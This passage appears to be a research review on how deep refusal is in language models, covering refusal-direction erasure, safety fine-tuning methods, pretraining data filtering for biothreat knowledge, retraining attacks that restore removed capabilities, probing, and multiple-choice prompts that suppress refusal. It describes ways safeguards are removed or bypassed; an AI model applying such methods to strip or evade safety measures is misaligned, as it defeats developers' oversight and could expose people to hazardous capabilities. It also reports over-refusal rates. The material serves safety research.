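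Nakamura gives two reasons not to call refusal shallow because of a low component count. The first is that ordinary concepts also produce low counts. In Llama and Gemma, the contrasts between English and French and between questions and statements had effective ranks only about two to three times that of the safety change. We wouldn't call a model's knowledge of French superficial just because a few dozen directions separate French from English.

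The second reason is that a deep computation can have a small readout. Many layers of nonlinear processing could write their conclusion into a few directions. A ticket barrier on the imaginary railway might likewise check a ticket against thousands of records and then show one red or green light. Someone who measured only the light would find a single dimension, and could change the result by covering it, but would not learn how much checking came first.

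### Where "no refusal" lies

Deleting a direction sets every representation's position along it to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that zero needn't mean "no refusal". Suppose harmless requests average 4 along the refusal direction and harmful ones average 10. Deletion moves them all to 0, which may be unlike anything later layers received in training. Moving them all to 4 instead puts them where the model normally complies. An affine function includes a constant, so it can place "no refusal" at a value other than zero.

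In one recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time, deleting the refusal direction produced gibberish, but moving representations to their average for harmless requests produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues tested on ten models whether their method could make a model refuse or comply regardless of the request. It gave more consistent control than adding the refusal direction alone, but the request still had some effect.

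They then tried more sophisticated erasers, including LEACE, which Belrose had helped develop. In these preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, LEACE didn't improve control of refusal and often made it worse.

Deleting the difference between the averages already makes the averages equal, which is all that the LEACE theorem requires. LEACE makes a smaller edit, but that doesn't necessarily give better control. LEACE also moves both groups to the overall average, which in the example is 7 if harmful and harmless requests are equally common. The guarantee doesn't cover what a model does at 7. An experimenter can shift the representations afterwards, but has to choose where to put them.

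If LEACE had removed all the information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, the model would have refused both equally often. LEACE may have fallen short because its guarantee doesn't cover new requests or later layers. Marshall and colleagues left open whether linear methods can fully erase refusal.

The trial also raises the question of what erasing refusal would mean. Gender in a set of biographies is an attribute of the input, and erasing it means that a reader can no longer tell the gender of a biography's subject. Refusal is a model's response to an attribute of the input. Erasing that attribute makes requests look alike, but the model could still refuse them all. Erasure in the LEACE sense is therefore not enough to stop refusals, and it may not be necessary either, since a model can comply while its representations still reveal that a request is harmful.

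### Training that reaches past the opening words

Any differences in how refusal works across models may come partly from the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models in three ways: imitating example replies, imitating replies that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference training. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless requests peaked partway through the network after plain imitation or ORPO, but grew gradually through the layers after training with reasoning.

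On one set of harmful requests, Llama gave harmful replies 65.5% of the time before training, 34.3% after plain imitation, 6.7% after imitation with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. ORPO therefore led to the fewest harmful replies, even though another method spread refusal more evenly across the layers. All three methods also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that looked dangerous, from 6.0% to between 34.4% and 59.6%. ORPO needs pairs of answers and used a different training set, which may explain some of the differences.

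*SafeEvo* (2026) identified components that support refusal in the Llama-3-8B base model and found that the set of components involved changed gradually during safety training. In that model, at least, refusal training seems to have modified existing components rather than added a layer on top.

Several 2026 methods try to extend the effect of training beyond the start of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* presents one that sorts pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard for the model being trained, and works through them in three stages. Its loss is that of standard DPO, which for a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$ is

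$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The slope of the loss with respect to $\beta m$ has size $\sigma(-\beta m)$. It is 0.5 when training starts but falls to 0.018 once $\beta m$ reaches 4, so a pair that the model already separates well has little further effect. After each stage, the method makes the current model the new reference, which resets $m$ to zero and lets training push the model further.

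The average rate of harmful replies on three unfamiliar sets of requests fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9%, and the success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. General ability changed by about three points at most. The improvement was largest for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. A version that introduced harder examples gradually but never updated the reference achieved 9.7 points of the 13.6-point reduction in harmful replies, so updating the reference explains only part of the reduction.

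The log-probability figures for tokens 20 to 100 mean that standard training made a typical unsafe token there about 27 times less likely, and staged training made it about 8,000 times less likely. On the log scale, staged training increased suppression in this later stretch by a factor of 2.7, but it also roughly tripled total suppression over the whole answer. It strengthened the effect nearly everywhere without making later tokens a larger share of it. This counts as deeper if depth means the strength of the later effect, but not if it means that effect's share of the total.

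Reaching later tokens matters because, as Lyu and colleagues argue, a harmful passage anywhere in a response can lead the model to continue it. One way to reach them is to reward a model for more than its final reply. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They use separate rewards for assessing the request's safety, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent and giving useful advice. To protect general reasoning, they also adjust the safety update $g_s$ whenever it conflicts with the update $g_r$ that improves reasoning:

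$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

If the updates point in partly opposite directions, the method removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues report that it improved safety without reducing reasoning ability in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The method is designed to preserve ability, so it gives no reason to expect that hazardous knowledge will disappear.

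*ShallowDefend* instead makes use of shallowness. Its models assess the user's intent, commit to complying or refusing, and then write a reply. One version of the training rewards a model for deciding to refuse in conversations known to be harmful and to comply in the others. Safe replies across five tests with multi-turn conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for a Llama model and from 46.1% to 93.4% for a Qwen model. On one test of harmless requests, refusals also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for the Llama model and from 7.2% to 26.4% for the Qwen model. Forcing the decision to be a refusal produced a safe reply every time, even before training. The method therefore concentrates control in a short passage near the beginning of the output, and it helps only as long as the model writes that passage itself.

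### More directions and durability

Most of these findings are compatible with the view that refusal is a thin layer, since a layer made of many directions can still be thin. In experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues, the effects of deleting independent directions added up, so having several meant there was more to remove but didn't prevent removal. Joad and colleagues' mixed direction stopped most refusals across eleven categories. Llama seemed resistant when Nakamura erased three components, but it rarely refused after losing twenty of its 4,096 dimensions.

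Nakamura also tested the connection between rank and robustness in a small network with 128 dimensions, which had to follow a safety rule on some inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a change with an effective rank of about 22, and deleting its 40 largest components reduced compliance with the rule to 26%. Adding a penalty to spread the change out raised the rank to about 42, and compliance stayed at 100% after the same deletion. With stronger penalties the rank levelled off at about 51, but networks with that same rank differed widely in robustness. One still followed the rule perfectly after losing 80 components, while another followed it only 10% of the time after losing 40.

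Further training can also remove a safeguard without deleting any directions, by changing how a network uses its signals. In the imaginary network, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 3 stops every refusal, and with two hundred signals a higher threshold would do the same. A real model may have no single threshold to raise, so we can't tell from the number of directions how much retraining its refusals would survive.

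## The view that only missing knowledge protects open models

Someone who has downloaded a model can keep changing its weights until it stops refusing, however many directions refusal depends on. If the knowledge that the refusals withheld is still in the model, the altered model can use it. Some researchers conclude that a safeguard in an open-weight model lasts only if the model lacks that knowledge.

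Refusal works like a classifier in front of the model, sorting requests into those to answer and those to decline. An attacker only has to change how a request is sorted, either by rewording it or by editing the weights. If the developer has removed the capability itself, getting past the classifier does not restore it. The attacker has to teach the model what is missing, which takes suitable text as well as computing time.

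Some unlearning methods may work more like refusal training than like removing knowledge. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common method, trains a model to push its representations of hazardous text towards a random direction. A network could do this by detecting the topic and scrambling the representations that follow, while the knowledge stays in its weights. Consistent with this, unlearned models tend to recover the knowledge quickly under further training.

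Data filtering is a better test of the view, since a model can't retain what it never learned. But an attacker can still teach the model the missing knowledge, so filtering helps only if teaching takes much more work than restoring suppressed knowledge.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch without text about biological threats and measured the computing power needed to filter it out. The first stage of their full filter searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Over 91% of the pretraining documents passed this stage. In the second stage, a small language model reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove. Running this second stage took about 0.83% of the computing power used to train the main model.

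Each of the main models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more instructive and specialist text. One model trained on the unfiltered data. For another, the researchers discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. For a third, they added the filter's second stage in the final phase only, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. The results therefore depend more on the crude blocklist than on the full filter.

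To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made two stricter versions. One drops questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other presents each answer separately and compares the probabilities the model gives them.

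On the first version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles representations of hazardous text. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects outside biology.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage under further training. Circuit breaking soon stopped working when the models were trained on unrelated encyclopedia text, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models showed substantial resistance even to training on text about the missing topics, over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards withstood.

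But 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of what each model processed in its original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the result to mean that the lost performance returns within 10,000 steps. They estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text.

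O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can almost certainly run thousands, but they expect the training text to be harder to get. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material should require scarcer expertise. They also say nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

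Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the missing data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, and most of the relevant sequences are public. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Training on the excluded proteins then restored almost all the lost performance, for at most $80 even with the largest model.

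Recovery in that model took three to six times as much computing as in one with 650 million parameters. But the larger model uses about four times as much computing per token, so much of the increase comes from its size. Filtering protects best when the missing material is hard to find, which was not the case here.

### Information supplied by the user

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for one who had a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering also gave better protection against several other attacks. But no defence they tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

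They point out that someone who can find such a passage could read it directly, so the model may add little. This is convincing when one abstract contains the whole answer, but less so when the hard part is combining many sources, because filtering removes facts more reliably than it removes the general ability to combine them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods by adding rewritten scientific documents to the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous topics. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

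It is unclear how far these results apply to current systems. The models handled only text, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers had stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, to save computing power for the filtering experiments.

### Finer filters

Removing whole documents discards useful text when only a few sentences need to be removed. If a town history includes one paragraph on how doctors treated cholera, a document filter has to keep or discard the entire book. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

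They express the effect as a slowdown. Let $L(C)$ be the loss on medical text that an unfiltered model reaches with computing power $C$, and let $\ell$ be the loss of a filtered model trained with the same $C$. Then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{L^{-1}(\ell)}.$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. These numbers look so large partly because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. If loss fell as $C^{-0.05}$, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise loss by 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by 19%. But the token-filtered models did lose medical ability, since they scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

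The advantage was smaller under retraining. The largest model filtered by token needed 13 times as many retraining tokens as one treated with RMU to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as many.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on token-filtered data refused medical questions about twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on document-filtered data refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

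Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. This also limits the refusals, because probes on the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train the model to refuse one and discuss the other. The filtered models resemble Model B in the railway example, which refused questions it lacked the knowledge to answer.

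In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from a model's training text and also regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model then had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. It also shows how much higher each model's loss on medical and biology questions was than the unfiltered model's before this retraining.

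| Safeguard | Tokens to recover, 113M parameters | Tokens to recover, 1B parameters | Added medical loss, 1B | Added biology loss, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

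At 1 billion parameters, suppression increased the retraining needed to recover medical ability 20-fold. The model treated with RMU scored lowest on medicine before retraining, but it needed only about a fourteenth as much text as the suppressed model to recover. A low score before retraining is therefore a poor guide to how much retraining a safeguard will withstand.

The table also counts against the idea that only missing knowledge protects a model. Filtering had removed most medical text from the training data of all four models, so the extra resistance must come from something else. Suppression may leave the weights in a state that makes medicine harder to learn.

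Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. It is also far below the 300 million in Deep Ignorance, but the two figures aren't comparable because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked larger models factual questions. A model's predictions may improve as soon as it picks up the vocabulary and style of medical text.

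### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering fails wherever the filter misses something. Instead of keeping hazardous text out, a developer can let the model learn from it but confine the results to parameters that can be deleted before release. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive topic to the layers of a network. With $h$ as the input, the output is

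$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h),$$

where $E_i$ is the module for topic $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. Switching the module off then removes most of what the model learned from that text.

In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the modular approach worked about as well as filtering. One training run also produced five versions of a model, each with different knowledge. When only half the training text had labels, the modular approach worked better than filtering. The filtered models did as well on the removed topics as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through.

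In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason for this tolerance of missing labels. Once labelled examples have shaped the parameters set aside for a topic, unlabelled examples of the same topic mostly update those parameters too. The researchers used a related method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took 92 million tokens after this method or strict filtering, and 13 million after RMU. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

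Both methods have to be in place from the start of pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to finished models made up of many "experts", subnetworks that are only used a few at a time to process each token. They added new experts, moved hazardous knowledge into them, deleted them and cleaned up the rest with RMU. One model's WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. After ordinary training on 250 million more tokens, it rose to 42.8%, while the accuracy of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

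This is weaker evidence about open weights than it seems, because someone who downloads the model would train it without the new experts. The researchers attached those experts during the extra training, when they could absorb hazardous material, and deleted them afterwards. The experiment shows that a developer can continue training a model before release without undoing the removal. Even under these favourable conditions, another model's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

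### Objections to filtering

Many harms require no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite letter has most of what it needs to write a threatening one. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier projects in which filtering out toxic text produced models that were sometimes easier to manipulate. When they tested one such group of models themselves, they found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining.

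They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or readiness to comply. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs independent testing, but it is plausible because a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words but can't work out the serial code on the imaginary railway's tickets from them. For other capabilities, the harmful uses are hard to separate from the harmless ones. Knowledge of computer security, for example, helps people both defend and attack systems. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no method that can separate such uses cleanly.

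Filtering can also remove legitimate science. Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% for the hazardous-biology classifier in Deep Ignorance, so most of what it flagged was harmless. Deep Ignorance found no overall loss, but that finding applies to subjects outside biology. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score on a general knowledge test, though they made up only 15% of its questions.

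Better classifiers should reduce this damage, which O'Brien and colleagues regard as a solvable engineering problem. With removable modules, a developer could also keep the full model for approved researchers and publish the reduced one. Neither approach helps a biologist who relies on the public version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists high costs and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties of filtering at scale. Some developers haven't yet attempted targeted filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

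The hardest objection to test is that capable models may infer what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from fragments in English documents. They worry that much larger models could learn dangerous skills from a few samples that slip through, or from examples in a prompt, so filtering would become less effective again beyond some model size.

So far, filtered models have instead fallen further behind unfiltered ones as both grow. Maiwald and colleagues also found that training on some families of viruses did little to help a model predict the families they had withheld. But their models could still infer some of what was missing. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, a model trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much on viruses as an unfiltered model did when both grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

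None of these experiments tested a large model that can reason at length about a problem. Such a model still couldn't deduce an arbitrary fact like the serial code, but it might work out a procedure that follows from general principles. Rathi and Radford reply that the model would have to do much of this reasoning in writing, which would give a monitoring system more chances to catch it, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without monitoring.

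## Does a probe that finds knowledge show the model uses it?

Researchers can test whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge by training a probe to look for it. Suppose a chat model refuses to discuss forged tickets for the imaginary railway, but a probe can read the genuine tickets' serial code from the model's representations. A defender of the thin-layer view would say the model still has the knowledge and refusal only hides it. A sceptic would answer that the probe learned from labelled examples how to extract the code, and the model may never have learned to do the same.

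The sceptic's worry is realistic, because a probe can find an answer that the model fails to give. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to report one value out of about 50 candidates, in text that contained competing variables. It picked the right candidate about a quarter of the time. When it was wrong, a linear probe could read the right value from its final representations in 73.9% of cases, compared with about 2% for guessing. Nothing suggests that the model was holding back, so it lacked the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition.

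### What else a probe can pick up

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe. A linear probe fits its training labels exactly if it can solve

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $x_i$ is the representation of example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. If each representation has $d$ numbers, there are $d + 1$ unknowns, so a solution nearly always exists when $n \leq d + 1$. A probe on representations of 4,000 numbers could therefore fit 1,000 labels chosen by coin flips. Testing on new examples usually exposes this, but not if the new examples repeat words the probe has already seen.

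*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise. The control task for part of speech gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "soup" might always be a 7. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that detected part of speech about as accurately.

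Control tasks can also misjudge a probe. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) predicted random labels with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels. When a word always gets the same random label, a representation that identifies the word also, in effect, identifies the label.

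It helps to design the control around the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which representations from a model's written reasoning would yield the right answer when transplanted. Earlier representations succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among representations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

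Probes for harmfulness may rely on the style of a dataset rather than on harmfulness itself. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on a Gemma model was 99.6% accurate on requests like those in its training data but only 29.5% accurate on an unfamiliar collection of harmful requests. The researchers suggest comparing such probes with a simple classifier that only counts short sequences of words.

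A probe can pass all these checks and still find something the model doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that play no part in their task. To learn whether a model uses an attribute, a researcher has to change the attribute and observe what the model does, as in amnesic probing.

### Moral judgment and refusal in OLMo-3

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (September 2026), Reblitz-Richardson combined probing with erasure, mainly on OLMo-3-7B. The model's developer, Ai2, publishes copies saved during training. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at each of 25 training stages. This constant score couldn't show how the representation changed, so Reblitz-Richardson also tracked three directions, each the difference between the average representations of morally loaded and neutral texts.

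After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral representation already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to its final pretrained form, and this rose to 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, which reduced the similarity to 0.757, and later training left it there. The refusal direction had a much weaker precursor, with a similarity of only 0.155 to the corresponding direction in the base model. That was still above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions stayed below 0.070.

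Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 exaggerates the difference. The 0.999 comes from late in pretraining, when any direction that settles down will resemble its final state, as the precursor of the refusal direction also did. The 0.155 compares the model before and after chat training. The matching figure for moral content is 0.757, which is still much higher, so fine-tuning seems to have kept most of the moral representation and built most of the refusal direction.

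Erasing the refusal direction lowered OLMo's refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00 on a mixture of borderline and harmful requests. Its accuracy on 48 moral scenarios was 0.73, against 0.75 without the edit, a difference of one scenario. But OLMo refused only a quarter of the requests before the edit, so its refusal rate could not fall far. Reblitz-Richardson also tested two other models and used a set of purely harmful requests, on which the starting refusal rates were higher.

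| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.604 |

In OLMo and Qwen, refusal disappeared while moral judgment changed no more than it did after random edits, though with so few scenarios, the test could miss a modest loss. Llama kept more than half of its refusals but got seven more scenarios wrong, while erasing random directions barely affected its accuracy. Erasing Llama's refusal direction at half strength made it get four more scenarios wrong without reducing its refusals.

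OLMo's result also depends on the method of erasure. A different method of erasing the same direction raised its refusal rate from 62% to 78%. Of 100 requests, the model began refusing 33 and stopped refusing 17. Reblitz-Richardson uses only the first method to support the claim that refusal is removable.

A further experiment tested what refusal responds to, using 42 pairs of matched requests. The model's moral judgment should differ between the two requests in each pair, and the experiment transplanted parts of one request's representation into the other's. The table shows how much of the full transplant's effect remained when the transplant covered only the main moral directions.

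| Moral directions transplanted | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Transplanting a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, and no number of moral directions reproduced more. So OLMo's refusals seem to respond to a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of what drives them lies outside the moral directions.

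This is less certain than it appears from the table. The experiment measured internal signals rather than replies, and the 95% interval for the overall difference between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to resolve the difference. The full experiment covers only OLMo. In a related test on Llama, moral content affected refusal (0.85) about as much as judgment (0.79), which may explain why erasing Llama's refusal direction damaged its moral judgment. The result for Qwen was inconclusive.

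Even before any edit, OLMo complied with 77% of requests when it had registered their moral content and 73% when it hadn't. A representation can therefore be readable yet have little to do with a decision that seems to call for it. The 48 scenarios are better evidence of an intact ability, because OLMo had to make moral judgments to answer them. But moral judgment isn't dangerous knowledge, and the study didn't measure whether the answers to harmful requests were correct.

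### Recognising harm and refusing

Even if OLMo refuses in response to a signal of harm, the signal and the refusal could be separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue that they are. Chat models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, which makes it possible to distinguish the signal of harm from the refusal. Harmful requests that the model answered were represented like other harmful requests at one point in the prompt, but more like other answered requests at a later point. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

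Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish their effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Models normally answer "No" for a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

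Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. But models also use the word "No" to refuse. In an example from their conference slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", as we would expect if the direction only promoted negative words. When a reader raised a similar problem, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may elicit refusal words without making the model actually decide to decline. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same.

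Other work partly supports the separation. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of a larger Qwen model's answers, but an apparent effect in Llama disappeared in a better-controlled test. *HARC* (2026) also describes separable directions and presents a training method that couples them. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* found that directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the chat model, while directions from any later stage of training had a much stronger effect. Chat models therefore seem to retain part of their representation of harm from pretraining, which later training modifies.

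Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. They used the signal to build a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's refusals. On prompts that persuade a model to comply, the safeguard was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

None of this shows that a model could carry out the harmful request, since a person can recognise a request for a forged ticket without knowing how to forge one.

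### Text that a model can recite

Recitation makes it easier to compare a probe with an ability, because a model either reproduces a text or doesn't. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used texts that the small model Pythia-70M had memorised, such as software licences, and paraphrases that it hadn't. A probe can separate one text from its paraphrase just by recognising the words. They therefore trained it on several pairs and tested it on a new one, then subtracted the accuracy of the same procedure on two unmemorised versions:

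$$g = \mathrm{acc}(\text{memorised, paraphrase}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{paraphrase, second paraphrase}).$$

This gap averaged 0.323 across the model's layers and peaked at 0.643. In a network of the same design with random weights, the gap averaged 0.188, more than half as much, although it had vanished by the last layer. The model's whole average therefore can't be attributed to memorisation.

Deleting the direction the probe used cut the peak gap from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the texts, and the average log-probability of their tokens fell by at most 0.116, so a typical token became at most 11% less likely ($e^{-0.116} \approx 0.89$). Rupa and Andy conclude that the signal the probe detects is separable from the mechanism that produces the recitation.

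The conclusion is plausible, but the deletion was incomplete. It was equivalent to one round of INLP, which can leave much of a signal in place. In Pythia, later layers also partly rebuilt the gap. The experiment shows that recitation doesn't depend much on the direction this probe found, though it could still depend on related information elsewhere.

The probe and the recitation also require different information. The probe only has to distinguish memorised texts from other texts, while reciting a licence requires hundreds of particular words. A model could lose the information that marks a text as memorised and still be able to recite it, or the other way round.

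Rupa and Andy found the reverse case in a tiny network that had memorised nine secrets. They suppressed recall by editing the weights, and separately by training the network to imitate one that had never memorised fixed secrets.

| Network | Probability of recalling a secret | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With memorised secrets | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| After weight editing | 0.000084 | 1.000 |
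| After imitating the clean network | 0.000026 | 0.922 |
| Clean network | 0.0000072 | 0.661 |

The clean network is the most useful comparison because it shows how well a probe does when there is nothing memorised to find. The imitating network behaved almost identically to the clean one, but the probe scored far higher on it, which means a trace of the memorised material had survived. However, the probe only distinguished the openings of memorised texts from other openings, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have recovered the secrets from the representations.

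Fast relearning did not establish that a network could use the knowledge a probe found in it. In a network with one secret, the probe could still detect the secret perfectly after various edits, and training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps. But the unedited network needed two steps by the same measure, and there was no comparison with a network that had never learned the secret, so the sentence may simply have been easy to learn. When the edited network was trained for 50 steps on background text without the secret, its probability of recall stayed below 0.0026. The probability for a network starting from random weights stayed below 0.016.

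A low probe score can mislead too. When Rupa and Andy trained Pythia to make the probe's task harder, a fresh probe at the last layer got every new text wrong. Reversing its answers gives 100% accuracy, so the zero score is not evidence of erasure. They therefore report $\max(a, 1 - a)$, where $a$ is the raw accuracy. This correction raises the chance level. With seven texts, a probe that guesses at random averages 0.656, so corrected scores should be compared with that baseline instead of 0.5.

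### Refusal in multiple-choice tests

Like a probe, a multiple-choice question supplies the possible answers in advance, but the model does the choosing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the 3,668 questions in WMDP, which cover hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They also removed the options and asked for answers in prose, repeating each question eight or ten times.

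Llama refused in about 10% of its prose replies and Qwen in about 1%. When the answer options were restored and the models were told to reply with one letter, they almost never refused. Both chose the right letter about as often for questions they had refused in prose as for questions they had always answered.

The instruction to reply with a letter mattered more than the options. On questions that Llama usually refused in prose but answered correctly by letter, the probability of a refusal-like opening was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but not the instruction. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05. In multiple-choice form, the questions' representations were also closer to those of harmless requests. Their similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.035, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 in prose and 0.03 for harmless requests.

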